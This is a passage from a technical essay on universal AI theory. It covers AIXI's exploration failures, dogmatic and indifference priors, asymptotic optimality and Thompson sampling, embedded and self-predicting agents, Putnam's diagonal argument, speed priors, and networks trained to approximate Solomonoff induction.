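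A simple policy shows that the class qualifies. An agent with a lifespan of $m$ steps acts at random for about $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimates the transition probabilities from the results, and then follows the policy that is best for those estimates. With a million steps, the random phase takes 10,000, or 1% of the lifespan, and the estimates have errors of the order of $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$, which is also 1%. The random phase's share of the lifespan and the estimation errors both shrink in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, so the average shortfall does too.

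The constant of proportionality can be very unfavourable. In a process with ten states, two actions and nonzero transition probabilities of at least 1/2, Hutter's argument guarantees only that random actions reach a given state within nine steps with probability at least $(1/4)^9$, or about one in 260,000.

In the discounted case, Hutter's proof also requires a horizon that grows without limit, so that a long random phase reduces the value by a negligible fraction. The weights $1/k^2$ give such a horizon, but geometric discounting doesn't.

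### Two doors

Suppose the agent's first action opens one of two doors, and the agent can never go back. In one environment, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the right door to a reward of 0. In the other environment, the rewards are swapped.

The best achievable average value is 1 in both environments. A policy that opens the left door with probability $p$ has an average value of about $p$ in the first environment and $1-p$ in the second. Its shortfalls from the best value add up to 1 however long it runs, so at least one is 1/2 or more. Therefore no policy is self-optimising for this pair of environments. Both have very short programs, so no policy is self-optimising for the class of all computable environments, and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply to AIXI's own class.

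A predictor would incur little loss here, because the first reward identifies the environment and the agent predicts every later reward correctly. An early prediction error adds a bounded amount to the total loss, which becomes negligible when averaged over time, but an agent's early mistake may permanently reduce the rewards it can obtain.

### Right predictions and wrong choices

An agent can also do badly for ever without falling into a trap. Let $\pi$ be the plan that the agent follows and $\pi^*$ the plan that is really best. The agent chose $\pi$ because it looked at least as good under the mixture, so

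$$V_\mu^{\pi^*} - V_\mu^{\pi} \;\le\; \big(V_\mu^{\pi^*} - V_\xi^{\pi^*}\big) + \big(V_\xi^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\pi}\big).$$

The same step turned convergent predictions into good decisions in the umbrella example, where both actions relied on one weather forecast that was checked against every day's weather. Here, the agent's error about $\pi$ goes to zero because it keeps seeing what $\pi$ leads to, but its error about $\pi^*$ need not, because it may never see any data on $\pi^*$.

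Suppose someone has lunch every day at a canteen, which is worth 0.6. A new café is either excellent, with a reward of 1 every time, or terrible, with a reward of 0 every time. The agent gives "excellent" a probability of 10% and discounts geometrically with $\gamma = 0.9$. If it tries the café and goes back to the canteen after a bad lunch, the expected value is

$$0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot (0.9 \cdot 0.6) = 0.586.$$

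The canteen's value is 0.6, so the agent stays there. Every day it predicts a reward of 0.6 and gets it. Its belief about the café remains at 10% because the agent sees no evidence either way. If the café is excellent, the agent loses 0.4 a day forever.

A more patient agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ would try the café, since doing so then has a value of 0.635. The agent tries it if the probability of "excellent" is above 13% for $\gamma = 0.9$ and above 1.5% for $\gamma = 0.99$. For any fixed $\gamma$, the agent won't try the café if its initial belief in "excellent" is low enough. If the horizon keeps growing, any positive belief is eventually enough, which is why a growing horizon helps in Hutter's result on ergodic processes.

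Hutter had conjectured that AIXI would still learn to act optimally on average in all computable environments. As Lattimore and Hutter (2011) recount in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010 by showing that AIXI stops exploring in some environments. The result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over this class. It surprised people because they expected such agents to strike the right balance between exploring and using what they know. In one sense the agents do, since the one at the canteen makes no mistake given its beliefs and its impatience.

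### Bad universal priors

Changing the universal machine adds at most a bounded number of errors in prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that no such guarantee exists for AIXI.

Take any computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives a reward of 0 for ever once it deviates. For a small $\varepsilon > 0$, define

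$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

This is again a universal mixture. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, both components predict the same percepts, so the agent's belief in $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating can earn reward only if $\nu$ is false, so the value of deviating is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. The agent therefore never deviates if the value of following $\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$.

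With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent is 99% sure that any deviation leads to hell, so it keeps doing nothing for a value of 0.02 even though 1 may be available. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. The change can ruin an agent but has little effect on a forecaster, because the original $\xi$ has a weight of 0.005 in the new mixture, which adds at most $\ln 200$, or about 5.3, to the bound on the total prediction error.

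The problem even affects sequence prediction when the predictor is an agent with a long horizon. Suppose the agent guesses bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that guesses only every third bit correctly gets an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would get 1/2, yet a suitable dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow the worse policy. This can't happen with a horizon of one step, because the agent then considers only the next reward, and the hell that the prior predicts for deviating from the policy comes later.

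For an agent with a lifespan of $m$ steps, Leike and Hutter construct a prior under which every policy is optimal. The machine that defines this prior first reads $m$ random bits, one for each step, and reverses the agent's binary action wherever the bit is 1. The resulting actions are uniformly random whatever the agent does, so its choices make no difference.

These results also undermine two ways of calling AIXI optimal. One relies on the intelligence measure that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed, which averages a policy's value over all computable environments with universal weights. AIXI scores highest by definition, but only if the measure and the agent use the same universal Turing machine. If they use different machines, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

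Every policy in this class is Pareto optimal. Any policy and a rival must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good as the policy in every environment.

The indifference prior looks contrived, because its shortest program is longer than the agent's life, so one could argue that nobody would choose such a machine. That argument is weaker for the dogmatic prior, since with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ programs for the original machine get only about eight bits longer. Requiring each machine to simulate the other with little overhead doesn't remove the dependence either, because someone still has to choose the reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent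 on the choice of machine. That seems right for AIXI in general, but it doesn't extend to ergodic decision processes with a growing horizon, where Hutter's theorem holds for any positive weights.

### Acting optimally in the limit

Since nobody can guarantee that an agent avoids every trap, Lattimore and Hutter compare it only with the best policy from its present situation onwards. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the difference $V_\mu^*(h) - V_\mu^\pi(h)$ goes to zero along the history that the policy produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of these differences over time goes to zero. The weak version allows an agent to keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time they take up goes to zero. Discounted self-optimisation is stronger than either, because it requires the difference to go to zero after every history.

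No deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least if the discount weights are computable. Suppose the action "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that becomes optimal here must reach some step $T$ after which it never goes down 29 times in a row. Now change the environment so that, after 29 consecutive downs following $T$, every further down gives a reward of 1. The agent never discovers this and keeps a value of at most 1/2, although always going down would have a value of about 0.75.

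An agent must never stop exploring if it is to be optimal in every environment. But a far-sighted agent may have to explore for so long at a stretch that exploration takes up a fixed share of its time. With weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that even weak asymptotic optimality is then impossible, although a growing horizon helps in ergodic processes.

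For geometric discounting, a weakly asymptotically optimal agent can be constructed. It acts as if the true environment were the first one that fits the history on a list of deterministic environments. At each step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it begins a burst of random actions that lasts $\log t$ steps. On average, it explores for fewer than 100 of the first million steps.

This guarantee holds only in the limit, and the agent can take extremely long to approach it. In the example with the 29 downs, a long enough burst finds the reward with a chance of about one in 500 million, so the agent needs about 500 million such bursts. The number of bursts in the first $n$ steps grows only like $\ln n$.

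### Exploring by sampling

Thompson sampling, a method for choosing between uncertain options, uses the agent's beliefs to decide what to try, whereas random bursts of exploration ignore them. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again.

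At the canteen, each draw has a 10% chance of selecting the environment with the excellent café, so the chance that the agent still hasn't tried the café after 50 draws is about 0.5%. If the café is terrible, the agent keeps eating there for a whole horizon, because it sticks with each draw for that long. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a horizon that covers 90% of the weight, that means 22 bad lunches.

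Leike and colleagues prove that this agent's expected shortfall goes to zero in every environment of any countable class. The proof repairs the step that failed before. The agent follows the best plan of each environment that keeps some of its belief, again and again, with a probability that doesn't shrink to zero. Accurate predictions for what the agent actually does therefore imply accurate predictions for each of these plans. Let $\rho$ be an environment that the agent draws late in its life. Then $\rho$ and the true environment $\mu$ nearly agree on the value of $\mu$'s best plan and on that of $\rho$'s best plan, so

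$$V_\mu^{*} \;\approx\; V_\rho^{\pi_\mu^*} \;\le\; V_\rho^{*} \;\approx\; V_\mu^{\pi_\rho^*}.$$

The agent's plan is thus nearly as good as the best one. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent also learns about environments that are too pessimistic, because the rewards it gets are higher than those environments predicted.

Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent still makes experiments that reduce its reward infinitely often, though with ever smaller probability. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents a randomised agent, Inq, that is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded. Another agent, BayesExp, has exploration phases in which it maximises its expected information gain.

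| Agent | Environments | What approaches the optimum | Discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random bursts | computable, deterministic | the value, averaged over time | geometric |
| BayesExp | computable, stochastic | the value, averaged over time | horizon grows more slowly than time |
| Thompson sampling | any countable class | the expected value | any weights with a finite sum |
| Inq | computable, stochastic | the value itself, with probability 1 | bounded horizon |

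None of these results guarantees that an agent avoids traps. Once an agent is caught in a trap, every action is equally bad and therefore optimal. An agent that kills itself at the first step, and gets a reward of 0 from then on, satisfies even the strong definition of asymptotic optimality. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because the trap "might contain hidden treasure".

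Thompson sampling's average reward approaches that of the best policy if the environment is recoverable and the discounting is reasonably regular. An environment is recoverable if an agent that follows the worst possible policy up to step $t$, and then switches to the best one, loses an amount that goes to zero as $t$ grows. The two-door environment is not recoverable.

Exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first always pays 0.999, one unknown machine among the other 100 always pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. A Bayesian agent with $\gamma = 0.99$ stays with the first machine and loses 0.1 over 100 rounds. Thompson sampling tries about 50 machines before it finds the best one and loses about 50. Whether asymptotic optimality is worth pursuing thus depends on how much reward the agent gives up by experimenting and how long it has to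 benefit from the results. In a world with traps, the cautious Bayesian agent looks more sensible, provided its prior is not dogmatic.

### Predicting one's own actions

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world that it predicts. But a real agent is part of the world, and the same laws that produce its percepts also produce its actions. The most direct way to represent this is to apply the universal prior to the whole sequence $y_1x_1y_2x_2\ldots$ and read off the next percept by the chain rule:

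$$M(x_t \,|\, h\,y_t) = \frac{M(h\,y_t\,x_t)}{M(h\,y_t)}.$$

This looks like AIXI's prediction, but it weights the hypotheses differently. In AIXI's mixture, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the percepts well. In the joint version, it also gains weight by predicting the actions well, including the one the agent is now considering.

Suppose a mountain road is either safe or dangerous. One hypothesis combines a safe road with an agent that takes it 90% of the time, and the other combines a dangerous road with an agent that takes it 10% of the time. Both start with probability 1/2. Crossing a safe road is worth 1, a dangerous one 0, and staying at home 0.6. If the action is an input, the probability that the road is safe remains 1/2 and the agent stays at home. If the agent conditions on taking the road, the probability rises to

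$$\frac{0.5 \cdot 0.9}{0.5 \cdot 0.9 + 0.5 \cdot 0.1} = 0.9,$$

and it goes. Philosophers call these two ways of deciding causal and evidential decision theory. The evidential answer is reasonable if whatever made the road safe also shapes the choice that the agent is making now. If the 90% only describes old habits, which play no part in this decision, the agent is talking itself into a dangerous trip.

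Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether an agent that predicts jointly would at least learn its environment. Solomonoff's theorem doesn't guarantee this, because no program can reproduce how such an agent chooses its actions. They therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

In this worst case the agent can fail even in a very simple environment, where each percept copies the preceding action. $M$ has the same problem with a sequence in which every bit appears twice. For some sequence of actions, the joint predictor's probability for all the percepts so far tends to zero, while the copying environment gives them probability 1. AIXI's mixture dominates that environment, so the joint predictor doesn't dominate AIXI's mixture.

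With normalised forecasts, the joint predictor learns every deterministic environment, whatever actions are taken. Nobody knows whether this also holds for stochastic environments. It is also unknown whether the agent itself would ever choose the harmful actions, so the result leaves a proof missing but doesn't show that such agents behave badly.

Wyeth and Hutter also describe a compromise, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by taking its conditional predictions of percepts, and then mixes these environments. Actions no longer affect the weights directly, and the new mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and the joint mixture.

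### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya et al., 2023) replaces planning with self-prediction. Its agent, Self-AIXI, has one mixture over environments and another over policies, which it uses to predict its own behaviour. At each step, it estimates how much reward would follow each possible action if it then behaved as predicted, and takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI instead searches through all sequences of future actions. Self-AIXI makes a small improvement at each step, and its policy mixture learns to predict the improved behaviour.

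Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI converges in expectation to that of AIXI if the class of policies contains Self-AIXI's own policy and the agent is "sensible off-policy". The second condition limits how much worse the agent's behaviour may be after an action it wouldn't normally take. The expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must be less than $1/\gamma$ times the shortfall on the usual path, so for $\gamma = 0.99$ it can be at most about 1% larger. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI satisfies this condition except in exotic cases, but it seems demanding, since an agent has the least practice in situations that follow actions it doesn't normally take.

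They also prove a counterpart of Hutter's theorem for Self-AIXI, with the further assumption that its predicted behaviour becomes almost as good, under the mixture, as the self-optimising policies. They do not yet know of an interesting class that satisfies all the assumptions. In experiments with simple approximations, self-prediction beat planning in three environments and matched it in two. Even where the convergence proof applies, Self-AIXI only becomes as good as AIXI, so a dogmatic prior over environments would harm both.

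### Agents in a world with other agents

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about its environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) drops this separation. The agents it describes assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which specifies how both the agent and its environment behave. An agent's choice can then be evidence about what other agents will do.

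This matters most when the other agents are similar. Suppose two copies of a program play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats its action as an input always defects, because defecting scores higher whatever the other does. If an agent instead believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability $p$, its expected score is $3p$ for cooperating and $5 - 4p$ for defecting, so cooperating is better when $p$ exceeds 5/7. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a universal prior favours such beliefs by itself, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

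Whether these agents' predictions converge depends on what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive probability to the universe it lives in. This is dominance over the true joint process, and it is hard to achieve when several agents predict one another. If we add the first agent's policy to the second agent's hypotheses, the second agent's best policy changes. We then have to add that new policy to the first agent's hypotheses, which changes the first agent's policy again. Meulemans and colleagues solve this problem by proving that there is a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can make consistent predictions about universes whose agents use the same inductor. Earlier work achieved something similar for agents that treat their actions as inputs, by giving every machine access to a "reflective" oracle.

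With a grain of truth, the agents' behaviour converges to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, each agent does almost the best it can according to its own beliefs about the universe, including how its choices correlate with those of others. These beliefs can be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as with the café. Meulemans and colleagues need additional conditions to prove convergence to an equilibrium in which the agents respond to the actual similarities between them.

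## What can be computed, and what is lost in approximation

No predictor that learns every computable environment is itself computable, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. $M$, its normalised version and the mixture behind AIXI all depend on what infinitely many programs eventually print.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published this argument against Rudolf Carnap in 1963. Carnap was looking for formal rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Putnam held that such rules should eventually detect every computable pattern, and that a program should be able to apply them. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no predictor meets both conditions.

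The proof uses the earlier construction, which builds a binary sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor $b$ gives probability at most 1/2. If $b$ is computable, a program can carry out the construction, so the sequence is computable. $b$'s forecasts don't converge on this sequence, and its log loss is at least one bit per symbol.

When applied to Laplace's rule of succession, this construction produces the simple sequence 010101…. The rule starts by giving each symbol probability 1/2, so we may choose 0. It then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so we choose 1. The two symbols are now equally likely again, so we choose 0 and continue in the same way. The rule gives the symbols of this sequence probabilities of 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on forever. A predictor that can learn alternation does better on this sequence, but applying the construction to that predictor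 produces a different sequence on which it fails.

The sequence is never much more complex than the predictor, because its program is the program for $b$ plus a few extra instructions. A 500-bit predictor therefore fails on a sequence whose program is only slightly longer than 500 bits.

The proof has a small gap, because a program may be able to compute $b$'s values only up to a rounding error and so be unable to determine whether one of them is above 1/2. *Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (Leshem, 2026) closes the gap by computing each forecast to within 1/6 and adding the symbol that looks less likely to the sequence. Guessing each symbol with the probability that $b$ gives it then produces, on average, at least $N/3$ wrong guesses in $N$ steps.

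### How M escapes

A similar argument shows that no program can list exactly those computable functions that return a value for every input. If $f_1, f_2, \ldots$ were such a list, the function $g(i) = f_i(i) + 1$ would be computable and return a value for every input, but it would differ from every function on the list. If the functions may fail to return a value, there is no contradiction, because $g$ can be on the list at some position $i$ and return nothing for the input $i$.

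Semimeasures avoid diagonalisation much as partial functions do. A partial function may return no value, and a program may stop printing, which leaves some probability mass unassigned. This lets $M$ dominate a class that contains it. The diagonal construction fails for $M$ because the estimates of $M(x0)$ and $M(x1)$ may still rise, so a program can never determine which symbol to add.

In *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Hutter (2003) remarks that, for prediction, it matters whether a mixture is computable in some sense, not whether it belongs to its own class. The weakest sense is limit computability, where a program produces estimates that converge to the right value but may rise and fall on the way. The following table summarises Hutter's comparison of classes by showing whether a function of the kind on the left can dominate all members of the class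 at the top.

| Dominating function | Computable measures | Lower semicomputable semimeasures | Limit-computable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable semimeasure | no | no | no |
| Lower semicomputable semimeasure | yes, $M$ | yes, $M$ | no |
| Limit-computable measure | yes, normalised $M$ | yes, normalised $M$ | no |
| Any measure or semimeasure | yes | yes | yes |

The first row follows from Putnam's argument. The last column does too, because a function is limit computable exactly when a computer with access to the answers to the halting problem can compute it. If we give such a computer to both the predictor and the person building the sequence, the argument works as before. Sterkenburg notes that the same argument works at every higher level of computability.

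The forum post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* asks whether Solomonoff induction is an ideal or an approximation. The table suggests it is not the highest possible ideal, since a mixture of all limit-computable measures would learn more environments. But no program could approximate that mixture, even in the limit.

### The problem returns in the forecasts

The table covers the values assigned to strings, but a forecaster needs the ratios of those values. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* that no program can approximate these ratios, the conditional predictions, from below for $M$. Sterkenburg later found a shorter proof.

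Suppose such a program exists. We write 1s until the program's lower estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, which must happen eventually because $M$ learns the sequence of all 1s. We then write a 0 and repeat the process. Each wait ends, because the record so far followed by 1s forever is also a computable sequence. The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and just before each 0, $M$ assigns probability above 1/2 to a 1. This contradicts the fact that $M$ learns every computable sequence, so the program can't exist.

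Leike and Hutter's original proof uses the sequence of repeated bits on which unnormalised $M$ fails. If a program could approximate $M$'s forecasts from below, we could define a new semimeasure that copies $M$'s forecast for the first bit of each pair and gives probability 1 to the second bit repeating the first. $M$ would dominate this semimeasure, so the product of $M$'s forecasts for the repeats would stay above a positive constant. But on that sequence infinitely many of these forecasts stay below a fixed number less than 1, so the product goes to zero and no such program exists.

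$M$'s forecasts and those normalised by Solomonoff's step-by-step rule are both limit computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to them. If we instead normalise by conditioning on the sequence never ending, the resulting values are not limit computable on some universal machines, because the program would have to determine which programs print forever. This is a practical reason to prefer Solomonoff's rule.

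Leike and Hutter compare a limit computation to an anytime algorithm, which we can stop at any time and which gives a good answer if it has run long enough. Nobody knows how long that is, and a later estimate can be worse than an earlier one. Sterkenburg objects that a forecaster must stop somewhere to make a prediction. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it. Otherwise, the forecaster is doing something no program can do.

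### Charging for running time

One way to get a computable predictor is to give slow programs less weight. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, divide each program's weight by its running time:

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps that $p$ takes to print $x$. Doubling the running time therefore costs as much as one extra bit of program. This makes $S$ computable, because the programs that need more than $T$ steps contribute at most $1/T$ in total. We can stop after $T$ steps and know how far off the estimate might be, which we never know for $M$.

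The computation is still impractically slow. The value of a string of length $n$ may be around $2^{-n}$, so the number of steps $T$ has to be at least about $2^n$, and in that time a machine can read any of about $2^{2^n}$ inputs. For only five symbols, that is 32 steps and four billion inputs. Filan and colleagues prove that doubly exponential time is enough and that polynomial time isn't. The second result follows from Putnam's argument. If $S$ could be computed in polynomial time, so could a sequence built to make its predictions fail, which contradicts the fact that $S$ learns to predict such sequences.

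$S$ is a semimeasure, and its ratios obey the chain rule. But printing $n$ symbols takes at least $n$ steps, so $S(x) \le M(x)/n$, and $S$ doesn't dominate even the environment in which it never rains. How much does this matter? Suppose that a 500-bit program takes $n^2$ steps to print the first $n$ symbols of a sequence. Then $S$ gives those symbols at least $2^{-500}/n^2$, and the one-line proof for deterministic environments limits the sum of its errors to

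$$500\ln 2 + 2\ln n.$$

After a million symbols this is 374, compared with 347 for $M$, and each tenfold increase in length adds 4.6. Because the total grows so slowly, the average error goes to zero, though occasional bad forecasts could still occur forever.

For noisy environments, Filan and colleagues assume that some polynomial-time function matches the true measure up to a constant factor. The relative entropy $D_n$ then grows at most like $\log n$. The earlier bound on the total excess loss holds with $D_n$ in place of $D$, so the average excess per step also goes to zero.

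Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior of 2002 gives each program a weight of about $2^{-2\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$. It is easier to compute, taking exponential time in general and polynomial time along a sequence that is computable in polynomial time. Doubling the length penalty does little harm when a short program prints the whole sequence. When the sequence is noisy, however, the programs have to contain the random data, and for $n$ tosses of a fair coin the extra penalty is about $n$ bits. Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for this prior only on deterministic polynomial-time sequences and leave the noisy case open.

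### Covering a smaller class

We can also restrict the environments or rivals to a class that a program can list. Leshem uses the primitive-recursive functions, which can be computed by programs using only loops whose number of repetitions is set before they start. Such programs always finish, and we can recognise them from their text alone. The class includes almost any forecasting method in practical use, as well as many with astronomically long running times.

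Leshem's "superpredictor" is computable and takes a weighted average of forecasters from this class, with more weight on those that have made fewer errors. It competes with every forecaster whose probabilities are fractions computed by a primitive-recursive function, and also with those whose probabilities such a function can approximate to any accuracy. The guarantee holds on every binary sequence, without assumptions about its source. If $e$ is a forecaster's position on the list, counting from 0, the superpredictor's expected number of wrong guesses exceeds that forecaster's by at most

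$$\frac{e(e+1)}{2} + \sqrt N\,\big(\ln((e+1)(e+2)) + 0.43\big)$$

once the forecaster has joined the average. For $e = 100$ and a million symbols, this is about 14,700, or 1.5% of the guesses.

The first term is the step at which the forecaster joins. A forecaster with a 20-bit program may be at about position one million, and would then join only after 500 billion steps. This delay keeps the computation manageable, because the superpredictor runs only about 1,400 forecasters at step one million.

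The superpredictor can't itself be primitive recursive, by the diagonal argument. It also can't match every computable forecaster, since on some computable sequence it guesses wrong at least a third of the time on average while another computable forecaster makes no errors. Leshem also constructs a computable sequence on which every primitive-recursive forecaster is wrong half the time in the long run, but a superpredictor's average loss goes to zero. Leshem adds ever longer lookup tables for that sequence to the list, which makes this result less surprising.

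The guarantee also concerns guesses rather than probabilities. If it rains at random on 60% of days, always guessing rain gives the fewest errors, with an error rate of 40%. Leshem proves that the superpredictor's error rate approaches this optimum, which requires its forecast for rain to approach 1 on average, not 0.6. So the superpredictor is self-optimising on average for this loss function, but its forecasts don't converge to the true probability.

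An ordinary mixture avoids this problem. It gives weight $1/(i(i+1))$ to $\nu_i$, the measure that corresponds to the $i$th listed forecaster. The terms after the first $k$ add up to at most $1/(k+1)$, so a program can compute the mixture to any accuracy. The mixture dominates every measure in the class, and Solomonoff's proof applies without change. For the measure at position one million, the bound on the total squared error is about 28. However, computing an accurate forecast can take a long time, because it may require a number of terms that grows exponentially with the length of the record.

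### Networks trained on random programs

A third approach is to train a neural network to imitate the mixture. Jordi Grau-Moya, Tim Genewein and colleagues did this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They ran programs on universal machines, with limits on length and running time, and trained networks to predict the output. After training, a network's parameters stay fixed, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the symbols it has read. They concluded that networks can learn universal prediction strategies from such data.

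Training a network to minimise log loss on sequences drawn from a mixture $\xi$ brings it closer to $\xi$, because the average loss of any other predictor $\rho$ exceeds that of $\xi$ by the relative entropy between $\xi$ and $\rho$. A real network never reduces this relative entropy to zero. Even if it is at most $\eta$ bits, the error in an environment with small weight can be very large, as in the example of the replaced forecasts.

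Li and Teng also prove a much smaller bound on the average error. If we draw environments with the mixture's own weights, the approximation adds at most $\ln 2 \cdot \eta$ to the expected total squared error. With $\eta = 0.01$, that is 0.007. The extra error in a single 20-bit environment may be around 10,000, but it adds little to the average because the environment's weight is about one in a million. This may help explain why a model can do well on benchmarks and badly on rare tasks. Li and Teng suggest adding more of the rare tasks to the training data. If a family of tasks makes up a tenth of the data, the approximation term in its bound is about $10\eta$, however rare the family was before.

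Putnam's argument limits how far these theorems apply to real networks. A finite $\eta$ over an infinite sequence would give a finite total error in every computable environment, and no computable predictor achieves that. So a network can stay close to the universal mixture only up to some length. In their results for finite training data, Li and Teng also assume that test sequences are the same length as the training sequences, and they leave longer ones as an open problem.

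### What each approximation keeps

The speed prior in this table is the version with weights $2^{-\ell(p)}/t(p,x)$, and the mixture is the one over primitive-recursive forecasters.

| Property | Speed prior | Computable mixture | Superpredictor | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | no | no | no | on average, up to a finite length |
| Dominance | no, but the shortfall is small for polynomial-time measures | over its class | not established | not guaranteed |
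| Monotonicity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Semimeasure | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Chain rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lower semicomputability | yes, computable | yes, computable | yes, computable | yes, computable |
| Convergence | on average over time, for polynomial-time measures | fast, over its class | not under noise | bounded error up to a finite length |
| Self-optimisation | on average over time, for polynomial-time measures | fast, over its class | on average over time, for the number of wrong guesses | bounded squared excess up to a finite length |

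For both the superpredictor and the network, a string's value is the product of the forecasts for its symbols, so the chain rule and the semimeasure property hold automatically. But neither dominates all computable measures, because no computable predictor can.

### Is the ideal a gold standard?

Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that algorithmic probability "can serve as a kind of 'gold standard' for induction systems". Sterkenburg compares this view to ideal epistemology, which studies standards of rationality that people can't fully meet but might approximate. On this view, more computing power would bring a predictor closer to the ideal.

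Sven Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023) that two common defences of Solomonoff prediction conflict. Defenders answer the objection that $M$ depends on the choice of machine by saying that different versions converge as the data grow, and the objection that $M$ isn't computable by pointing to computable approximations. But computable approximations don't always converge to the same forecasts. On the sequence 010101…, Laplace's rule keeps forecasting probabilities close to 1/2, while a predictor that can learn alternation becomes almost certain of each symbol. Both count as approximations of $M$ because, as Sterkenburg observes, any computable method does for a suitable machine and suitable limits on computation.

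Suppose that translating between two machines takes 20 bits. Under Li and Teng's bounds, ignoring constant factors, training on one machine's mixture and testing on the other's adds an error of at most 20 if the approximation is perfect. If the approximation is off by $\eta = 0.01$, the bound has a further term of $4^{20}\eta$, or about 11 billion.

A defender can still answer Neth with a weaker claim. Two computable mixtures over the primitive-recursive forecasters, with different weights, both converge to the truth in every environment of that class, so they converge to each other. The class also doesn't depend on a choice of universal machine. The dilemma therefore still allows agreement in a very large class of computable environments, though not in all of them. I expect most practical forecasters would be satisfied with that if the convergence were fast enough.

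Sterkenburg goes further and objects that Occam's razor, the preference for simplicity, adds nothing to the proof that $M$ learns every computable environment. The proof rests on dominance, which $M$ has whether or not we describe it in terms of short programs.

Advice to prefer simple hypotheses is also of little use until someone specifies a language for describing them. Every predictor implies some notion of simplicity, because it corresponds to a code in which a string with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. Under the code for Laplace's rule, a run of a thousand 0s takes about 10 bits and a thousand alternating symbols take about 1,005, so the alternating sequence counts as more complex than a typical random one.

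The best reply is that weights affect the speed of learning. At most $2^k$ hypotheses can have weights of $2^{-k}$ or more, so every mixture has to favour some hypotheses, and the error bound is smaller for those it favours. With weights based on program length, $M$ provably learns environments with short programs quickly. But this guarantee is relative to the chosen language, and the theory does not show that nature tends to produce environments that are simple in that language. Sterkenburg seems right that the case for Occam's razor has to come from outside the theory.

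Mingard and colleagues reported in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025) that networks with randomly chosen parameters are much more likely to compute functions that a standard compression method can describe briefly. They argue that this bias helps networks generalise when the data are also simple, and they liken it to Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg accepts that the finding may be important but doubts that the comparison explains anything. The bias belongs to particular networks and a particular kind of compression, and the useful question is which data it suits.

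Leike and Hutter ask less of an ideal. They want a theoretical answer to how to learn, and require only that "any ideal model must at least be limit computable", since otherwise no ordinary computer could approach it. $M$ meets this condition. Li and Teng's theorems also show that closeness to a fixed mixture has measurable value, at least on average and up to a finite length. But the average uses the weights of one machine's programs, and the theorems don't show whether those programs resemble a real source of data, such as the weather.
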